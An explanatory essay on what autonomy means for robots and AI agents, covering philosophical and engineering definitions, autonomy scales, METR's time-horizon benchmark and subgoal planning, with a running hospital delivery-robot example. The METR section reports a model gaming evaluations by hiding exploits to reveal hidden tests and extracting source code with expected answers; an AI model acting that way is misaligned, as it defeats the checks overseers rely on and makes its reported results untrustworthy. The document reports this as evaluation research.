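# What autonomy means for artificial agents: definitions and their limits

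## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

Autonomy means self-government. Philosophers and political theorists apply the word to persons and states. Engineers and computer scientists apply it to robots, vehicles, drones and programs that work without a person steering them, and this technical use is common and rather loose. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers that had some form of the word in their title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 235 contained a definition, but only 98 stated it explicitly and the rest implied it. Another 238 used "autonomous" purely as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle".

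Definitions of machine autonomy fall roughly into three families. *Operational autonomy* means that a machine can carry out its task without human intervention while it runs. *Subgoal autonomy* means that it chooses the steps towards a goal that someone else has set. *Emerging autonomy* means that it develops rules, strategies or goals that no designer specified, whether through learning, self-organisation or interaction with others. These names are shorthand, and writers in each family use their own terms and do not always agree on what those terms cover.

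### Agents, principals and goals

An *agent* is a system that senses its environment and acts on it in pursuit of a goal. The *environment* is everything outside the system that it can sense or change. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) quotes a well-known definition by Franklin and Graesser, which adds that an agent acts "so as to effect what it senses in the future". Even a device as simple as a thermostat meets this definition, because it reads the temperature of the room, switches the heating, and then reads a temperature that its own action has changed. Franklin and Graesser do not count a payroll program as an agent. It has inputs and outputs too, but printing the March salaries normally doesn't change the figures it will read in April.

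The remaining terms are easier to explain with a machine that has more to do. Suppose a hospital pharmacy loads a delivery robot with medicines that must reach a ward two floors up by noon. On its way, the robot finds the lift out of order. While it stands at the doors, a patient asks it for help.

The pharmacy is the robot's *principal*, the person or body for whom an agent acts and who may give it goals. The principal may be different from the designer, the company that built the robot and wrote its software, and from the operator, who watches the robot on a screen and can take over the controls. Getting the medicines to the ward by noon is the robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Reaching the lift was a *subgoal*, a step towards the delivery, and the robot can drop it without giving up the delivery. Whether a goal is final depends on whose goal it is. The pharmacist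 wants the medicines delivered to help patients recover, so the robot's final goal is a subgoal for her.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the designer has given delivery by noon a 10, late delivery a 4 and no delivery a 0. At the lift the robot estimates a 30% chance that a mechanic will finish in time, and a 90% chance of making noon by a detour through the east wing. If it misses noon, it will still deliver late. An agent that weights each outcome's number by its probability gets:

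- waiting: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8
- detour: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

The machine takes the detour. If stopping for the patient first would cut the chance of delivering by noon to 50%, that option scores 7. The utility function assigns no value to helping the patient, so helping counts only as lost time. *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) uses "final goals" and "utility functions" interchangeably, which is common and mostly harmless. But a utility function contains more information, because it also specifies how a late delivery compares with none.

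### Moving by itself and giving itself the law

"Automatic" and "autonomous" both begin with the Greek *autos*, "self". The second half of "autonomous" comes from *nomos*, "law". Omicini (2018), in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, quotes an Oxford dictionary entry that glosses the Greek adjective as "having its own laws". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links the second half of "automaton" to movement. On these readings, an automaton moves by itself, while an autonomous being gives itself the law by which it acts.

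According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* entry, the ancient Greeks used the word "autonomous" for self-governing cities and rarely for individual people. Immanuel Kant established the idea in moral philosophy. For Kant, autonomy is self-legislation, meaning that the will of a rational being is a law to itself, independently of appetite, desire or the prospect of happiness. Because this law doesn't depend on any one person's wants, it must hold for every rational being, and that makes it the moral law. People who sell autonomous vacuum cleaners don't use the word in Kant's sense.

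*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) traces the technical use of "autonomous" to a contrast with conveyor belts and robot assembly lines, where engineers fix both the goals and the means in advance. A machine with any choice over its means is different enough from an assembly line to need another word. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses two terms to separate the engineers' sense of autonomy from the philosophers'. An agent with "weak autonomy" chooses the means to goals that come from outside, while one with "strong autonomy" can also define its own goals and values, and rebuild the standards by which it evaluates them.

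Philosophers have complained that engineers' usage blurs autonomy into mere automatism, and some engineers also want to separate the two, but they disagree about how. Pianca and Santucci treat the automatic and the autonomous as distinct, perhaps even opposite. They describe an automatic system, such as a driverless underground train, as one that performs a fixed set of tasks under prescribed rules, does not learn, cannot choose new goals and is highly predictable. They first sketch autonomy by reversing these features. The AI researcher Luc Steels, whose view appears in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, holds that every autonomous system is automatic but can also form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. Most robots cannot do this, so they remain under their designers' control even when no one is handling them.

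The two accounts largely agree about the hospital robot. If its software holds a list of alternative routes and it takes the next one, it is automatic on either account, however clever the detour looks. If it has learned over months of trips which corridors get crowded before lunch, it has some claim to autonomy on both. It would be hard to say on which trip it became autonomous. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* concedes that learning algorithms run more independently of their programmers and users than a coffee machine does, and that the boundary between autonomy and automatism is fluid.

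### Autonomous from whom, and about what?

Some of the disagreement arises because people call a machine autonomous without saying about what or from whom. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation, so "the robot is autonomous" is incomplete in the same way as "the hospital is north". A full statement has the form *x is autonomous about matter m with respect to y*. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, adds that context matters, since x may be autonomous from y in one setting and not in another.

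Whether the robot at the lift is autonomous depends on what *m* and *y* stand for. If *m* is the route and *y* is the operator, the robot is autonomous, because nobody at the screen told it to try the east wing. If *m* is the goal and *y* is the designer, it is not autonomous at all, because the designer chose the numbers in the utility function, the pharmacy typed in the ward and the deadline, and the robot can't change any of them. If *m* is getting up two floors and *y* is the building, the robot is not autonomous either, because it needs a working lift. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) calls an agent "dependent" when it lacks autonomy from something with regard to a resource and a goal. Autonomy can also change over time. If a fire alarm hands all movement over to the control room, the robot stops being autonomous from the operator even about routes until the alarm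 ends. All these statements can be true of the same robot, so two people who disagree about whether it is "really" autonomous may have a different *m* or *y* in mind.

Castelfranchi distinguishes between an agent's autonomy from its environment and its autonomy from other agents, which he calls social autonomy. An agent is autonomous from its environment if a stimulus does not by itself fix the response. Closed lift doors send a robot with a delivery upstairs looking for another way but make no difference to a robot whose ward is on the ground floor, because each robot's response depends on whether its own goal is already satisfied. Social autonomy can be executive, over how to reach a goal, or motivational, when the agent's goals are its own. Castelfranchi regards motivational autonomy, or "goal-autonomy", as the complete form. Of these two, the delivery robots have only executive autonomy.

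Sanchis takes a similar view, objecting to models that treat autonomy as a global property of an agent and proposing to speak only of autonomy with regard to a particular attribute. Philosophers of personal autonomy do the same for people. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an addicted smoker who is autonomous in general but cannot govern this one habit. Kant's moral autonomy does not fit this account because it belongs to every rational being simply because it is rational. A being either has it or lacks it, without reference to a particular matter or a second party. The relational account therefore suits engineers' uses of the term and personal autonomy, but explains little about self-legislation.

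### Three ways to look at one delivery

Each family of definitions picks out a different part of the robot's morning.

Kim and colleagues define operational autonomy as the degree to which the human operator stays uninvolved while the robot runs. An observer would therefore check whether anyone had to step in between the pharmacy and the ward, such as a technician steering the robot away from the lift by remote control or a porter restarting it. How the robot arrived at the detour does not matter under this definition.

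Subgoal autonomy concerns how the robot responded when its plan stopped working. It did not choose its goal of delivering by noon, and that goal stayed fixed. But it could look for another lift, wait, call a porter or deliver to other wards first. An observer would want to know whether it compared such options or merely followed an instruction that already named the east wing.

The robot might have goals of its own when it responds to the patient's request. Castelfranchi describes requests and help as cases of *goal adoption*. Agent x adopts a goal from agent y when x comes to have the goal because x believes that y has it, and x keeps it only as long as that belief lasts. If the patient wants a glass of water, the robot that adopts this goal also wants the patient to have water, and drops the goal if the patient says never mind. Castelfranchi contrasts this with goals that someone has written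 in from outside, where the agent has no real choice. Seeing a robot stop to help therefore does little to settle whether the goal is its own. The robot may be following an instruction its designer included, such as "assist patients on request". Or it may have learned, over a year of interrupted deliveries, to stop if there is half an hour to spare and otherwise call a nurse, a rule that nobody wrote. Definitions of emerging autonomy require a history of that second sort, which an observer can't see by watching only one delivery. Pianca and Santucci, following the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, use "full autonomy" for something more demanding, the capacity to decide one's own final goals.

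### Does the word have a core?

These uses may have no single feature in common. Collins, Ball and colleagues (2024) argue in *Autonomy: A Family Resemblance Concept?* that a robot can be autonomous in a weaker sense that bears a family resemblance to autonomy in humans. The phrase "family resemblance" goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used games as his example. Chess resembles patience in some ways and football in others, but we can't find a feature that all games share and that makes them games.

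Collins and colleagues consider autonomy in teams of humans and robots. They argue that an autonomous team needs members who share an ultimate goal and can flexibly adopt intermediate ones. This requires social intelligence (the ability to work out what others think and want) and a limited form of authenticity. A robot that met these requirements could count as autonomous without having everything the word implies when applied to a person.

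There may be no single set of necessary and sufficient conditions for autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner and a hospital delivery robot both work unsupervised. The hospital robot and a human porter can both find their way round a broken lift. The porter and Kant's moral agent can both ask whether the delivery is worth making. The vacuum cleaner and Kant's moral agent have almost nothing in common, but there is no obvious gap in the chain between them. An exact definition would still be possible for a given purpose, such as a safety standard for hospital corridors, and it would not conflict with an equally exact definition that a philosopher had drawn up for another purpose.

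The study of human autonomy lends the proposal some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes the concept as "essentially contested", the philosopher Joel Feinberg counted at least four meanings of the word in moral and political philosophy alone. The word was therefore already ambiguous when robotics adopted it. This ambiguity can make research findings seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater robot autonomy led people to trust the robot more and another in which it led them to trust it less. In their view, both results could be correct because the first study apparently measured how little a human intervened and the second how capable the robot's mind seemed.

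These varied uses may still share a common core. The Stanford entry mentions one candidate, the idea of acting on factors that are somehow one's own, but "somehow" leaves largely unexplained what makes a factor one's own. Castelfranchi's relation is another, since every technical use considered so far fits its form, but the form doesn't specify which ways of filling in its blanks count as autonomy. Family resemblance has a similar problem, because resemblances are easy to find. Even a coffee machine works unsupervised for a minute or two. Someone still has to decide which resemblances count, and for the hospital that will depend on whether the question is how many operators to employ or who is responsible for the patient in the corridor.

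## When does a machine operate without human intervention, and how is that measured?

In research on human-robot interaction, autonomy usually means "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) quote this definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and adapt it to software agents built on language models. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever issues the request, which can be another program. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. A specialist that needs the chatbot's approval for every step therefore has little autonomy, even if no person is involved.

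Research on software agents was already using the term "autonomy" in the 1990s. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) cites Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), among others, for listing autonomy as a mark of an intelligent agent, along with reactivity, proactivity and the ability to interact with other agents. Wooldridge (1999) defines agents as computer systems "capable of autonomous action in some environment in order to meet their design objectives", but the definition does not explain "autonomous". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes this definition and explains autonomy as the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control.

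By Molina's own definition, an agent is autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn a request for that task into a sequence of actions by itself, and if those actions also fulfil the request. Suppose a delivery robot drops its load of medicines down a stairwell and keeps going, and nobody notices until morning. The robot meets the definition from human-robot interaction because it ran for hours without an operator, but it doesn't meet Molina's because it never delivered the medicines.

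Definitions in robotics also differ over whether autonomy belongs to the machine or to its relationship with people. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz find both views in the literature. The relational view defines autonomy by who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the machine's behaviour, and the other by what the machine can do alone. Bradshaw and colleagues, whom they cite for the second view, divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, the capability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A robot can have either without the other. It might recharge itself and clear its own jams while an operator steers it, or navigate by itself but need daily attention from a technician.

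### What counts as an intervention?

A hypothetical robot, A, delivers medicines on a single hospital ward. Before its first trip, a technician spent two days mapping the ward. Over the next 100 deliveries, an operator watched the robot on a screen but never touched the controls. A porter freed a stuck wheel twice. On 30 trips the robot carried controlled drugs, and a nurse had to press a button before the drawer would open.

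Robot A needed 2 interventions if only rescues count, and 32 if approvals count as well. If watching counts, a person was involved in all 100 deliveries. None of these figures includes the two days of mapping, without which the robot might not have completed a single delivery.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy in terms of the user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. The operator at the screen would seem to be involved in this sense, but the user here is the pharmacist who requested the delivery. Read strictly, the definition would let a robot company's remote staff rescue a stuck machine any number of times without lowering its autonomy. They presumably don't intend this, but anyone who counts interventions has to decide whose interventions to count.

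Approval raises a different problem, because the nurse's button may have nothing to do with what the robot can do. The law might require it. If the law changed and the hospital removed the button, the robot would become more autonomous even though its software and hardware stayed the same. Feng and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. But no one designed the porter's two rescues into the system, and the hospital can't eliminate the need for them by changing a rule.

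To account for set-up, Goodrich and colleagues distinguish a robot's chances of success from any starting state from its chances when someone can choose that state. A ground robot that falls out of an aeroplane at the start of its mission will fail however good its software is. Putting robot A on its charging dock every evening is a mild form of choosing the starting state. The difference between the two chances shows how much the robot's success depends on such preparation.

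A count of interventions also depends on people knowing when to step in. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which users of AI agents were unsure what the agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A low count may therefore mean either that the machine needed little help or that people didn't realise when it needed help.

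### Four scales and what they grade

Researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question with levels. The oldest of the scales considered here is Sheridan and Verplank's, from 1978, which has ten. According to Goodrich and colleagues, Sheridan's levels take a certain capability for granted and grade the relationship, in the sense of who is responsible for initiating, terminating or intervening in the behaviour. Molina gives a shorter scale of the same kind:

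1. The system provides information, and the user decides and acts.
2. The system recommends an action, and the user carries it out.
3. The system acts, but only after the user confirms each action.
4. The system acts while the user supervises and may intervene.
5. The user specifies the task and the system does everything else.

Engineers often call levels 1 to 3 "human in the loop" and level 4 "human on the loop". Robot A is at level 4 on most trips, but when it carries controlled drugs it drops towards level 3, at least for opening the drawer. The same robot can therefore operate at two levels in one morning.

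The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) has a six-level scale for cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise. At level 0 the driver does everything. Level 1 adds a single automated system, and level 2 combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all aspects of driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take control. At level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs none under any conditions. Engineers call the conditions that limit a system its *operational design domain*, which Molina explains as the geographical, meteorological, traffic and other constraints within which the system is guaranteed to operate correctly.

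The driver's role changes between levels 3 and 4. Systems at levels 4 and 5 both operate without a driver and differ only in the range of conditions they can handle. A shuttle that serves one car park in dry weather and a taxi that covers a whole city in the rain can both be at level 4, so the level is informative only alongside the operational design domain.

Feng and colleagues grade the role left to the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the role can vary while everything else stays the same, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. A collaborator edits a plan the agent has drafted, and they divide the tasks. The collaborator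 might keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work, asks for the user's views on which literature to pursue, and responds to comments, but the user may have no way to take over. Approvers and observers have less to do than consultants.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE scale to AI agents in general, with levels from A.0 to A.5. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it can perform a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of them. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. At A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

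| Scale | Levels | What it grades | Treatment of operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 10 | Who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the behaviour | Takes capability for granted |
| SAE | 6 | How much of the driving the car does, and how ready a driver must be | Limited at levels 3 and 4, unlimited at level 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | The role left to the user | Held fixed, so that only the role varies |
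| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 6 | How many tasks the system does alone, and how much oversight the principal keeps | Limited at A.4 |

A level on one of these scales doesn't translate into a level on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is especially hard to convert because it combines the number of tasks with the amount of oversight. An agent that does one task with no oversight might be at A.1, because it has only one task, or at A.5, because it does all of its tasks. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by grading only one thing, but as a result their levels don't indicate whether the agent will succeed.

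### Two robots, one ward and twenty wards

A second robot, B, delivers across twenty wards, including some whose layout changes every week. If we count only rescues, robot A needs 2 per 100 deliveries on its one mapped ward and robot B needs 10 per 100 across its twenty. Assuming no trip needs more than one rescue, A completes 98% of its deliveries unaided and B completes 90%. Anyone who defines autonomy as the absence of intervention will rank A well above B, because B needs rescuing five times as often.

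Suppose instead that the hospital needs 100 deliveries to each of twenty wards, 2,000 in all, and that Robot A can't work outside its own ward. Robot A completes 98 of them unaided, or 4.9%, and a person has to carry the 1,900 for the other wards. Robot B completes 1,800 unaided, or 90%, so it now ranks above Robot A, though neither robot has changed.

If a share *w* of all deliveries goes to A's ward, A completes 0.98*w* of the total unaided and B completes 0.90. Robot A leads only if *w* is above 0.90/0.98, about 92%, so a hospital that sends nearly everything to that ward should prefer A. These completion rates don't account for how long each rescue takes. If A's two rescues each need a technician for an hour and B's ten each need a passing nurse for a minute, A uses 120 minutes of human time per 100 deliveries and B uses 10.

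Molina proposes grading a system by the diversity of situations in which it performs well enough, as well as by the level of intervention. By this measure, a car that copes with both a clear motorway and a crowded city centre is more autonomous than one that copes only with the motorway. None of the four scales is likely to distinguish robot A from robot B. People supervise both in the same way, and both work alone under limited conditions, so each scale could place them at the same level.

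Goodrich and colleagues have a measure that makes the choice of conditions explicit. A robot's *behaviour potential* is the set of all courses of events that its algorithm can bring about within a time limit. Its *success potential* is the subset that passes through a goal state. Dividing the size of the second set by the size of the first gives what they call fulfilment:

Fulfilment = |success potential| / |behaviour potential|

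A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds and never needs help. If we use deliveries in place of courses of events, robot A's fulfilment is 0.98 when the environment is one ward and about 0.05 when it is twenty wards. The ratio doesn't determine which environment the hospital should use, but calculating it requires specifying one.

The paper illustrates the measure with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. In the harder version, the robot moves in the direction it intends only 40% of the time and incurs a penalty whenever it moves towards a wall. The best policy the computer finds is to linger near the start, because the narrow passages on the way to the goal carry too much risk of a collision, and the robot's fulfilment is low. In an easier version, the robot moves as intended 90% of the time, has a longer time limit and gives more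 weight to distant rewards, and its fulfilment is high. The low score in the harder version partly reflects the robot's unreliable movement, which would be the same with or without supervision.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement for software agents is the *50% time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model will complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

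1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where reliable times are lacking, METR uses estimates.
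3. It connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with the task, and launches six independent runs of each task.
4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the reviewers correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

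The curve is logistic. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies, it uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is half an hour, only a quarter of its 50% horizon.

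A model with a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In January, METR (2026) moved to an enlarged task set called Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new values mostly lay within the old margins of error. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

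The clearest sign of trouble came in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested on the same basic scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon then depended on what to do with these runs:

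| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from the model's other scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

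The scoring dispute also bears on what autonomy requires. The model extracted the answer from hidden source code without human help, by a route nobody had suggested. If autonomy means only the absence of human intervention, this was as autonomous as an honest solution. METR's standard method counts it as a failure because the model broke the terms of the task, so the score reflects compliance as well as capability.

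Longer tasks may solve only part of the problem. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

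### Why a long task is not a long time alone

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. In its FAQ, METR rejects the common interpretation that a model with this horizon can work by itself for 16 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

An agent can also run unattended for much longer than its time horizon. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are separate pieces of work that a thousand people could do at once. But an agent with a one-hour time horizon could work through them one after another, running unattended for weeks.

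More fundamentally, METR's test holds independence constant. In every run, the agent receives its instructions and works without human help or approval until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or computation. The horizon therefore measures how capable a model is without intervention, not how often people would need to intervene in ordinary work. In Feng and colleagues' terms, two companies could deploy the same model with the same horizon, one with a user who approves every command and one with a user who only observes.

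Ordinary work is also less tidy than benchmark tasks, since it draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and a program often can't check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, Naam puts the length of real internal tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. Naam's larger claim, that the benchmark trend overstates real task lengths by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, is less secure. It relies on benchmark figures extrapolated from a general capability score, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Any of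 these numbers still leaves a large gap between the benchmark and real work. A success rate also doesn't measure how long an agent ran before someone stepped in, and a task that an engineer rescued halfway through may still count as a success.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal material to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capability was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. Even a confirmed acceleration would be weak evidence of autonomy, because a researcher who consults a model every five minutes may work twice as fast while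 the model remains at the lowest of Feng and colleagues' levels.

### Thermostats, background processes and other people's goals

Goodrich and colleagues test their measure on a thermostat that controls an air conditioner but no heater. It switches the air conditioner on when the room is at or above the target temperature, and off otherwise. Its goal is to bring the room to the target or below within 20 minutes, from any starting temperature between −30 and 30 °C. With a powerful enough air conditioner it always succeeds, so its fulfilment is 1, the highest possible score, compared with 0.90 for Robot B.

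They accept this result. The thermostat is autonomous in that it needs no human input, but its behaviour potential is small because it can do so few things. Its perfect score also depends heavily on the goal, since giving a machine an easier goal can raise its fulfilment. In a room at −30 °C, the thermostat succeeds by doing nothing. If the goal were to keep the room at 21 °C, the same device would fail all winter.

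Software can score high in much the same way. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously in the background, doing many calculations without supervision. It has high autonomy but low *agency*, which they define as the capacity to formulate an intention for an action and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts the action, so that the word can apply to machines. An agent that has a browser and many other tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency than the calculator agent but less autonomy.

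Feng and colleagues separate agency from autonomy because developers can control them separately. Taking away an agent's browser reduces its agency, while requiring approval before it sends an email reduces its autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead treat autonomy as one of four components of agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect the environment, so a system that can only recommend trades has less of it than one that can execute them. Under their definition, taking away the browser would reduce the agent's efficacy but not its autonomy. Their disagreement with Feng and colleagues here is mostly about which word to use for the whole and which for the part.

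The distinction helps explain why companies describe their agents differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which requires that language models direct their own processes and tool use. If someone wanted the calculations done, the background process would fit OpenAI's definition. It would hardly fit Anthropic's, because it has one tool and no real choice about how to proceed.

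These measurements don't depend on where the machine's goal came from. The hospital chose the wards, METR wrote the tasks, and someone set the thermostat. Even refusing an order doesn't show that a machine has a goal of its own. Molina points out that an autonomous car may reject a passenger's instruction to ignore traffic laws because its developer made obeying them a permanent goal. A car that had arrived at the same rule by itself would drive the same route with the same number of interventions, so it would get the same score.

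## What does an agent decide when it chooses its own subgoals?

A driverless train and a robot that plans its own route can both run all day without anyone stepping in, but only the robot has to work out what to do next. Castelfranchi calls this control over how to reach a given goal *executive autonomy*.

The terminology for subgoal autonomy varies somewhat. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi reserve "executive autonomy" for an agent that may only carry out a plan someone else has fully specified. Their closest term to subgoal autonomy is "planning autonomy", the freedom to choose a plan.

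What an agent decides depends on how people hand over the task. If a pharmacist tells a delivery robot every turn to take, it only has to carry out her instructions. If she asks for the medicines to be on the ward by noon, she leaves the plan to the robot, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call *open delegation*. They argue that open delegation is often necessary, not just a way to save effort, because a good plan depends on local, up-to-date facts. From the pharmacy, she can't see that the lift has stopped. She may also leave the timing open. If she tells the robot to bring more saline when the ward runs low, the robot has to decide what counts as low.

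### Who takes part in the decision?

Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, define autonomy by who controls the decisions about how to pursue a goal. The less other agents (people or programs) intervene in those decisions, the more autonomous the agent is with respect to that goal.

Suppose an operator wants to keep the robot out of the east wing. She can lock the door, which changes the robot's environment. She can send a message that the corridor is flooded, which changes its beliefs. Or she can order it to wait at the lift, which sets its subgoal for it. Barber and Martin treat freedom from this last kind of intervention as the main dimension of autonomy.

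Whether orders deserve this special place is debatable. If the robot believes every message it receives, a false report of a flood determines its route as firmly as an order would. Barber and Martin concede that a change inside an agent can be hard to trace to a particular intervention, and they suggest classifying each message by its main effect. The two cases still differ, because the robot could check the report with its camera, whereas an operator with authority over it doesn't need to convince it of anything.

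Barber, Martin and Graser (2002), in a presentation with the same title, place agents on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent at 0 obeys commands and makes no decisions, while an agent at 1 plans alone and may also give orders to others. Agents in between decide together. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, explain that sharing a decision limits an agent's autonomy in proportion to the number of agents involved. On the simplest reading, if the robot, a porter and a lift-scheduling program settle the route together, the robot's autonomy is one third.

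That fraction treats all participants alike. If the porter and the scheduling program accept whatever the robot proposes, the robot effectively decides alone but still scores one third. A robot that plans alone in a building with only one route scores 1, though it has nothing to choose between.

Barber and Martin, like Castelfranchi, tie autonomy to a particular goal, and assign a separate degree of autonomy for each one. A thermostat is autonomous in keeping a room within a temperature range, but not in choosing its set point. Whether it is autonomous overall then depends on which goal matters more.

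The degree of autonomy can also change while the agents are running. An agent might hand over a decision when it runs short of time, or take one over when conditions change too fast for a group to confer. *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* (Martin and Barber, 2006) reports that this flexibility can significantly improve a system's performance compared with a fixed arrangement. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe point out that someone must then recognise when a change is needed. If the agent does this itself, it must also decide whether to remain in charge.

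Huber proposes a different measure in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, one that would register the false flood report. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the three kinds of internal record that a BDI agent keeps. Huber counts the layers of reasoning and representation along the shortest path between an outside influence and each of the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities. If one procedure writes every incoming message straight into the robot's beliefs, its belief autonomy is 1. If the robot first stores the message as an unconfirmed claim and a second procedure checks it, the count is 3. Nothing outside could influence an agent with an infinite score, and Huber remarks that such an agent would probably be "completely sociopathic". The measure has its own weakness, since a checking procedure that approves every message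 adds as much to the score as one that rejects false messages.

### From a goal to its preconditions

The oldest way to produce subgoals automatically is classical planning. A designer describes each available action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and its effects. For the hospital robot, the descriptions might look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
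|---|---|---|
| Load | Robot at pharmacy | Medicines on board |
| Drive to main lift | Robot on ground floor | Robot at main lift |
| Ride main lift | Robot at main lift, lift working | Robot on second floor |
| Drive to ward | Robot on second floor | Robot at ward |
| Unload | Robot at ward, medicines on board | Medicines at ward |

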